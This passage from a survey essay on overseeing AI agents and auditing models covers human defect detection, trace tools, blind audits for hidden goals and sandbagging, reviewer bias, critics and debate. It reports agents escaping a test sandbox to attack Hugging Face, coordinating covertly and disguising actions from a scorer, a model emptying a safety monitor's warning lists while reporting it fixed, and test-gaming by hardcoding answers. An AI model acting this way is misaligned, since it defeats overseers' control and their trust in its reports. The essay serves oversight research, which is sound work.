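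Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Guessing would score close to zero, because they had to find and repair the fault. In one task, which was to add up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero and the program would give $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it.

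| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked further but produced no evidence of the defect | 28 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had checked the code in a way that couldn't expose it. People rarely skipped checking or misread the evidence. In 23 of the 28 tasks in the second row, the checks were general, such as asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In the other five, the person tested for a sensible risk that was not the problem.

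A reminder to check the code would have helped these 28 little, since they were already checking it. They needed to know which requirements the automatic checks had not tested. One participant worked this out without help, noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, and found a defect by trying a mix.

The table depends partly on how the researchers interpreted people's actions, because someone who reads the code carefully and decides it is fine leaves little evidence of having thought about it. Success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% average is a poor guide to other kinds of code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

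### What confidence, logs and gaze showed

Participants were confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they handed in faulty code. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence on silent-defect tasks was 4.30 after a success and 4.12 after a failure.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people gave these ratings after the task, and finding a fault probably makes them feel they checked well. The ratings were also more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing different people.

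According to the logs, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62% of their time not typing on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by keystrokes could easily mistake careful checking for inattention.

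Gaze was a less reliable sign. Participants wore glasses that recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Overall, people made fewer fixations a minute when they fixed a defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations a minute on the task they got right, so the overall difference probably came from differences between people. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures.

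Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

Participants improved more clearly after the first round, when they saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The share of people who made extra checks stayed at about 92%, but the share who produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%. Feedback may have taught them to choose better tests, but practice could also explain the rise, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

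### Understanding a trace and finding its errors

Other studies test whether people can understand a trace, which is easier to measure. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning, actions, files and use of time. Eight people answered questions about one run with AgentGUI and another with an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and their accuracy was 93% instead of 80%. The paper doesn't report how accurate random guessing would be.

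The study's questions were about facts such as how long a step had taken or which files the agent had produced, and participants received guidance on where to look. In one of the four runs, the agent had to write a prompt that would help a model answer medical questions, but it broke its instructions by copying answers to the practice questions into the prompt. With that prompt, the model scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on new ones. This run would have been a good test of error detection, but the study didn't measure whether participants noticed the cheating.

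*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how researchers make sense of long agent runs. Each of 14 researchers submitted two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for 84 minutes on average, collecting or producing about 170 papers, reports and other items. Participants then had about 20 minutes to review each run, one in a standard chat window with a file viewer and the other in the Atlas interface, which adds a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected.

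All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, even though the standard log contained the same decisions. Their median workload rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. Both results are opinions, so there is no chance level to compare them with, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show that participants verified the agent's work more accurately.

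Atlas helped one person correct a mistake. One of the six participants who kept using it for about a week had concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. One case is not enough to tell how often a clearer view exposes errors.

Better comprehension doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because people answering a comprehension question know from the question what to look for, while overseers have to work that out themselves. People can also perfectly understand a false record. If the pizza log falsely shows that the agent added three items, a person who reads it would answer a question about the log correctly and still approve the wrong order.

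Dissanayake and colleagues' counts suggest how little better reading might achieve by itself. Nearly everyone who found a silent defect did so by checking further, producing evidence of the defect and then recognising it. The share of tasks in which people completed all three stages was:

(65/71) × (35/65) × (30/35) = 30/71 = 42%

If a better display made everyone recognise the evidence they had produced, the last fraction would become 1 and the result would rise to 49%. If instead every further check had produced evidence, with recognition unchanged, the result would be 78%. This is a rough illustration, since people who don't think of the right test may also be worse at interpreting it.

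### The attack on Hugging Face

Participants in these experiments had a few short tasks to check and knew that checking them was their job. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of thousands of agents on a system that should have isolated them from the internet. Some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

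No person could have followed the agents' conversation as it happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Reading every message and file at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

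Staff had seen similar behaviour before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

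Heavy agent activity had made the store unavailable, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

The decision on 27 June resembles the cases in which programmers had evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant. The responders had found the message board. The comparison isn't exact, because they were looking at an earlier incident and nobody yet knew what would follow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

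Information also got lost between people, much as it does when agents report upward. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, more than a week after responders had found it.

Oversight failed during the attack partly because the tests ran without the automatic review systems that OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI says that its product safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but it made this claim after it knew what had happened.

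OpenAI learned of its role in the accidental attack partly from the victim, Hugging Face. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. METR's investigators did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes mainly from the company.

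Even afterwards, Wijk and colleagues couldn't read the whole record. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places because the agents being studied had disguised some of their actions, although every case they saw was small. Those agents had worked on ways to disguise them because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts.

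## Audits by teams with different access to a model

METR's investigators could count what they found in the Hugging Face transcripts but not what they missed. Most oversight has this problem, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't show whether there was nothing to find or the auditors missed something.

In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. The red team knows what it planted, so it can check whether the auditors are right.

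Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent Anthropic built to look for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found unexpected behaviour in the Claude 4 models, but nobody knows how much it missed there.

Blind audits can also show whether auditors do better with more access to a model:

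| Access | What the auditors can do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Send the model messages and read its replies |
| Control over the text | Write the start of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's part |
| Internals | Read the model's activations, for example through sparse autoencoder features, or change them |
| Training | Train the model a little further and see what changes |
| Training data | Search the texts that the model learned from |

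### Four teams and one hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how developers rate its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The investigation was open-ended, so guessing would almost never have succeeded.

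The result shows that people can discover a goal that a model has learned to hide. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Four teams are also too few to show how much it helps to see inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues' brief summary doesn't include each team's access, the time it took or the evidence that led to its answer, but even the clearest possible pattern would be weak evidence. Suppose the only team without access to the model's internals was also the only team that failed. If access made no difference, the one failure would still fall on that team one time in four. With six teams, three of them with access, and three successes, chance alone would match the successes exactly to the teams with access one time in 20. Teams also differ in skill, and a team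 can't repeat the same audit once it knows the answer.

Language models can play the game as many times as researchers want. Anthropic gave the game to agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read its internals. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and training data search were key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model.

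Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so the results don't establish which tools would help people most.

The success rate determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden goal, and let d be the share of such goals that the audit finds. If the auditors never raise false alarms, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is:

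P(hidden goal) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an audit finds nothing, that probability falls to 2.7% if the audit detects 75% of hidden goals, but only to 8.8% if it detects 13%. Without blind audits, an overseer has no good way to estimate this detection rate.

### Models that hide what they can do

The assumption of no false alarms failed badly in a later audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked people to find models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on tests than they could. A sandbagging model could hide dangerous abilities from its developer.

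The red team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it, so the password could be used to verify which models were sandbagging. The other three models were benign, but the red team could give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

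Three or four auditors worked on the models in two phases.

| Access | Time allowed | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, test transcripts and internals | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus further training | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, and calling every model benign would get three right.

In the first phase, the auditors accused all three benign models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. The distracting habits made benign models look suspicious. Sandbagging models were hard to spot because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine.

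The auditors got more accurate results from the models' internals than from the transcripts, but they couldn't tell when to trust those results. They used probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, in this case one linked to deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also responded to double negatives.

Further training was the most effective method. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But benign models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. If the auditors kept their correct verdict on the other sandbagging model, they must still have been wrong about all three benign ones. The extra 80 hours may also explain some of the progress.

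Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution because it restores a sandbagging model's performance even if nobody has detected the sandbagging. They warn that it may work less well on a model that sandbags on its own than on one with a planted password. Because they had only one team of auditors, they couldn't estimate how often any of these methods would succeed.

### One auditor and 2,100 transcripts

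A person can also do very well in a blind audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test of a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The red team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. An automated agent called Petri generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to study the results.

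He judged all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time if he had flipped a coin for each. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was working again.

The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models this evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the sabotage by opening the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Subagents lose warnings in much the same way when they report to an orchestrator, and checking the original material helped there too.

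This was an easier test than the search for sandbagging, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The researcher also has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. The two studies therefore don't show that two hours with an automated agent works better than 240 person-hours without one.

### Which tools help an investigator

Comparing auditing tools takes far more audits than people can carry out. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

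The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, not a person. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended every audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if a second language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour. There is no fixed chance level, and guessing ten commonly suspected behaviours, such as flattery, would sometimes succeed without any investigation. The results for each set of tools are therefore best compared with those of the same investigator using conversation alone.

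| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's part, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without it, the three text tools were no better than ordinary conversation.

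Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Average success on these models rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with the five internal tools. The same tools lowered success by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from demonstrations, and no tool of any kind raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

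Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator didn't use well. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the output of each tool separately, without an investigator, and found that useful output often failed to improve the audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- The investigator neglected the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so.
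- The tool led it astray. Steering changes a model's activations to make its answers more honest, but steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. This is an unfaithful view, and the investigator followed the false leads.
- The investigator misread the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The labels of its active features mentioned competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

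The internal tools helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had sparse autoencoder feature labels. But two of the text tools with a helper did better still, at 15 of 16.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped to expose this. But when the model had to write the user's part of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then knew what to test, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

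These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that internals and training data were key to the earlier game. The two studies used different models, tools and investigators, and the investigator in AuditBench couldn't search the training data. I think the value of seeing inside a model depends heavily on the model and the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger investigators to need less help with their tools. Nobody has yet run a comparison of this size with human investigators.

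### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural behaviour

All these audits used planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than behaviours that develop by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations. Training can also introduce flaws. In an earlier version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data caused some models to write the user's next message after finishing their own reply. The researchers retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

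The investigator in AuditBench also had an advantage that real auditors lack, because every model had something to find. It could list ten suspicions with no penalty for the nine that were wrong. The task was much harder in the search for sandbagging, where some models were not sandbagging.

Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour a model develops by itself. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models to underperform directly, so they could do so without planning it in their reasoning text. A model that developed the habit by itself might write its plan there, where a monitor could read it, but it might also adapt to avoid detection.

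Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects what auditors can see, though the direction of the effect varies. They trained a small model to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and produced 163 versions that each reliably showed one of three biases. They used a tool that translates activations into words and counted how many of the words related to the bias.

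Among versions with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more of the bias (a correlation of 0.49). Among versions with a gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less of it (−0.40). A more realistic model can therefore be easier or harder to audit. These are only correlations, and the auditor was again a language model.

Wang and colleagues also describe models that had learned in training to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, the models gave no reasons. Questioning such a model would fail because the training had damaged it, so the failure would be little evidence of how well questioning works on a normal one.

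For these reasons, the success rate on planted behaviours is a poor estimate of the success rate on behaviours that arise naturally. Blind audits are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating that rate, as long as the comparison covers models trained in several ways. AuditBench would have made the internal tools look much better if it had included only the models that were easiest to audit.

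### Evidence that may disappear

Auditors may also lose some of the evidence they have now. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. Its forecasts are expert judgement, supported by a literature review, and nobody has measured most of the changes it describes.

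| Present source of evidence | What could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | New designs could let models reason in internal states that people can't read |
| Tests before release | Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour |
| Memories and messages in text | Future systems may store memories as numbers, or keep learning after release |
| Internal activations | Models' internal concepts may become less like human ones |

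The report identifies more than twenty such risks. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the findings, argues that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but that newer methods aren't ready to replace them. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will become dominant and how much developers can learn from tests that tempt a model to misbehave.

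Jordan Taylor led both this report and the sandbagging audit. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor suggests that auditors today can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it, and that models without this awareness, such as the most difficult sandbagging models, are much harder to catch. The contrast between the two audits by people fits this view, although the audits also differed in many other ways.

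If models learn to behave well during tests, auditors will learn less from conversation alone. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues on these grounds that evaluators need to see inside models. Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it has an interest in getting this access. AuditBench can't settle the question, because none of its 14 behaviours involves acting differently during a test.

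Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning text that a monitor approves of, the model may learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. A source not used in training would still provide an independent check.

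## Changing how reviewers judge: order, explanations and AI help

Reviewers can miss a fault or flag work that has none. The auditors who looked for sandbagging models did both. Changing how reviewers work often reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, which an accuracy score may not show. Signal detection theory uses separate measures for how well reviewers distinguish good work from bad and how readily they flag work.

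### Discrimination and criterion

The theory starts from two rates. H is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and F is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags by mistake. From these it calculates discrimination, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A reviewer who can't tell faulty items from correct ones has a d′ of 0. A reviewer with a negative c flags items readily, while one with a positive c needs more convincing before flagging them.

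Suppose reviewer A flags 90% of faulty items and 30% of correct ones. Her d′ is 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81, and her c is −½(1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. Reviewer B flags less of everything:

| | H | F | Accuracy with equal numbers of faulty and correct items | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reviewer B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

Reviewers A and B are equally accurate and equally good at telling the items apart, but A is more suspicious. This matters a lot when faults are rare. If 50 items in 1,000 are faulty, A catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 285 correct items, while B catches 35 and wrongly flags 95. A's accuracy falls to 71% and B's rises to 89%. A is still the better choice if missing a fault is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because she catches ten more faults but raises 190 more false alarms.

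A new display or procedure can change both d′ and c. When Ray and colleagues showed online workers error maps from the most helpful attention head, d′ for spotting the model's failures rose from about 0.34 to 0.51, and c fell from 0.19 to about zero. The workers had become better at telling when the model would fail, and also more willing to predict failure.

### Detailed traces and false alarms

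*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to study five language models as overseers. It included no human overseers, so its results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

The models checked restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks based on real Yelp reviews. In one task, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food and service on a modest budget. An assistant recommended either Le Sel, which met every requirement, or Chateau West, which was too expensive. The overseer could always see a review that showed the fault. Half the recommendations were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

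Some recommendations came with a procedural trace, a written account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its answer. The shortest trace had four steps. A detailed one covered each requirement, and the longest also included a claim that the assistant had re-examined the requirement the wrong restaurant did not meet. A template produced all of them, so a longer trace was not evidence of more careful work.

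Here the overseers caught nearly every error whatever the trace contained, but they rejected more and more correct recommendations. Developers often worry instead that a confident trace will make an overseer gullible. The table combines all five models.

| Trace | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
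| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have rechecked | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed traces shift the criterion (how readily a reviewer reports an error) but leave discrimination (how well a reviewer tells errors from correct work) intact. The rise in false alarms is well supported, but the values of d′ and c, which measure discrimination and criterion, are less reliable. The models missed about four errors out of 285 with no trace and none with a detailed trace. Those four errors account for more than half of the change in c, because the z-score of the hit rate changes steeply near 100%. The errors were also so easy to catch that the test couldn't show whether a trace helps or hinders an overseer when a fault is well hidden.

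The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations when shown no trace and 96% when shown the longest one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, averaging 94.4 out of 100, as when it rightly accepted one, averaging 94.9.

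Part of the problem was that the reviews in the results above did not show which restaurant they described. About 60% of the wrong rejections cited this. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut Qwen's false alarm rate with the longest trace from 96% to 65%, and that reason did not appear again for any model. But false alarms still rose with longer traces in three of the five models. Many of the remaining rejections were made because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

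Whether this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed trace is worth adding only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. People may respond to traces quite differently, since a reasonable-looking process seemed to reassure some of Magentic-UI's users.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's advice help people and which mislead them. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. One group worked without the assistant, and nine groups saw different selections from its output. Each group had about 72 people.

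The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant correctly judged only 60.5% of these as "accurate" or "inaccurate", compared with 50% for random guessing. Raters without help scored 69.3%. Those who saw search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine groups.

Seeing the assistant's quotations but not its verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They relied on the assistant too much, although the instructions warned them in several places that its output could mislead.

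People probably treat quotations as something to check and a reasoned verdict as a finished answer to accept. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues sorted the cases by the final verdict and did not check every intermediate step.

The assistant was more useful when the sentences were divided between it and people. On all 1,918 sentences, it scored 87.7% by itself, and a majority vote of unaided people scored 80.6%. Using its verdict when it was confident and people's votes otherwise raised accuracy to 89.3%. When those people also saw the quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well, as it did here.

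In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the forms of help that pushed raters toward a conclusion did harm. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set in that round, up from 75.1% in the first. An organisation that adopts such a tool therefore has to keep testing it as its reviewers gain experience.

### Forming a view first

Another way to limit an AI's influence is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, that it can reduce overreliance.

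A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no such benefit. As Neely (2026) describes in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI that the researchers made less reliable over time. The AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and never in the last block. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

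Physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first. In the last block, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the other group. This difference could be luck in such a small trial, and Neely reports neither a statistical test of it nor the score expected from guessing. A physician who always followed the AI in that block would have scored zero, so both groups must often have gone against it.

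The last block was also unusual because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which could explain the conflict with the earlier evidence. Committing to an answer protects a good first judgement from bad advice, but it doesn't improve a poor one and may make people more attached to it. If the mismatch confused the physicians from the start, they had few good first judgements to protect. Neely also notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that most real failures are less abrupt.

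In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They estimated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, researched the question online and then gave a final probability. They ended up more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Giving an initial estimate didn't prevent this effect. The experiment can't show whether it made the effect smaller, because no group saw GPT-4's answer first.

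### Help from AI critics

An AI critic looks for flaws in another model's work and describes them to the reviewer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared two critics, ChatGPT and a specially trained model called CriticGPT, with contractors who reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Both critics caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge a task needed.

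A good AI critic doesn't guarantee a good human-AI team. Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. A person who adds nothing to the critic's accuracy isn't providing an independent check on it.

*Confirmation bias* describes how deference to a model could produce misleadingly good results. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. The paper's new analysis suggests that many of them may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. If people were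 deferring, their scores would improve with each better model even if they never learned to catch its mistakes.

When several reviewers read the same critique, their judgments may also stop being independent. In a small study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original human reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored them, meaning they stayed close to the first assessment they saw, or they may have agreed because the critique was right. There was no correct rating to compare theirs with, and four people are too few to show which explanation holds.

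### Debate between two AIs

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to oversee systems that know more than they do. The proposal depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, because a capable opponent will expose the flaws in a false argument.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. Judges chose one of the two claims before the debate and again after it, so guessing would score 50%.

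The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would probably doubt that American policy in the 1970s had restricted a market for them. The experiment therefore tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs as well as fill gaps in knowledge.

| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
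|---|---|---|
| Two AIs debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI argues for one claim and answers questions | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Judges read a debate | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| The same judges then discuss it with each other | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Judges in groups vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, though the first row makes its effect look stronger than it was. The judges in that row started below chance and finished only modestly above it, at 57.6%. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, too few to rule out that this final score was due to chance. They scored nine points higher than people who heard only one AI, but that gap could also be due to chance. The third row is better evidence that people do better than chance after a debate, although those judges' improvement was not statistically significant after correction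 for the number of tests.

Voting scored highest, but Carro and colleagues calculated its scores by regrouping judges from the other experiments, so they are not independent confirmation. Discussion added nothing to what people had learned from the debate. For an organisation with several reviewers, collecting separate judgements looks at least as good as holding a meeting, and takes less time.

Confidence also predicted accuracy better here than it did when people checked agents' work. Judges who read a debate on the claims they were judging were right 61.3% of the time overall. They were right 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, which was the case for 27.6% of judgements. An overseer could accept those confident judgements and send the rest for further review, although a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

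Debate did not help language models as consistently as it helped human judges. When the researchers gave the models no beliefs about the topic, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A developer who replaces human judges with models can't assume that debate will help the models too.

Other experiments with people found less benefit. One of Jain and colleagues' nine groups saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts on each sentence and did about as well as people without help. That group may have ignored the arguments. In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered two-choice questions after talking to an older ChatGPT model. Those who saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%, the others scored 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. Both experiments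 used a single round of argument, with no rebuttals.

### When debaters exploit the judge's biases

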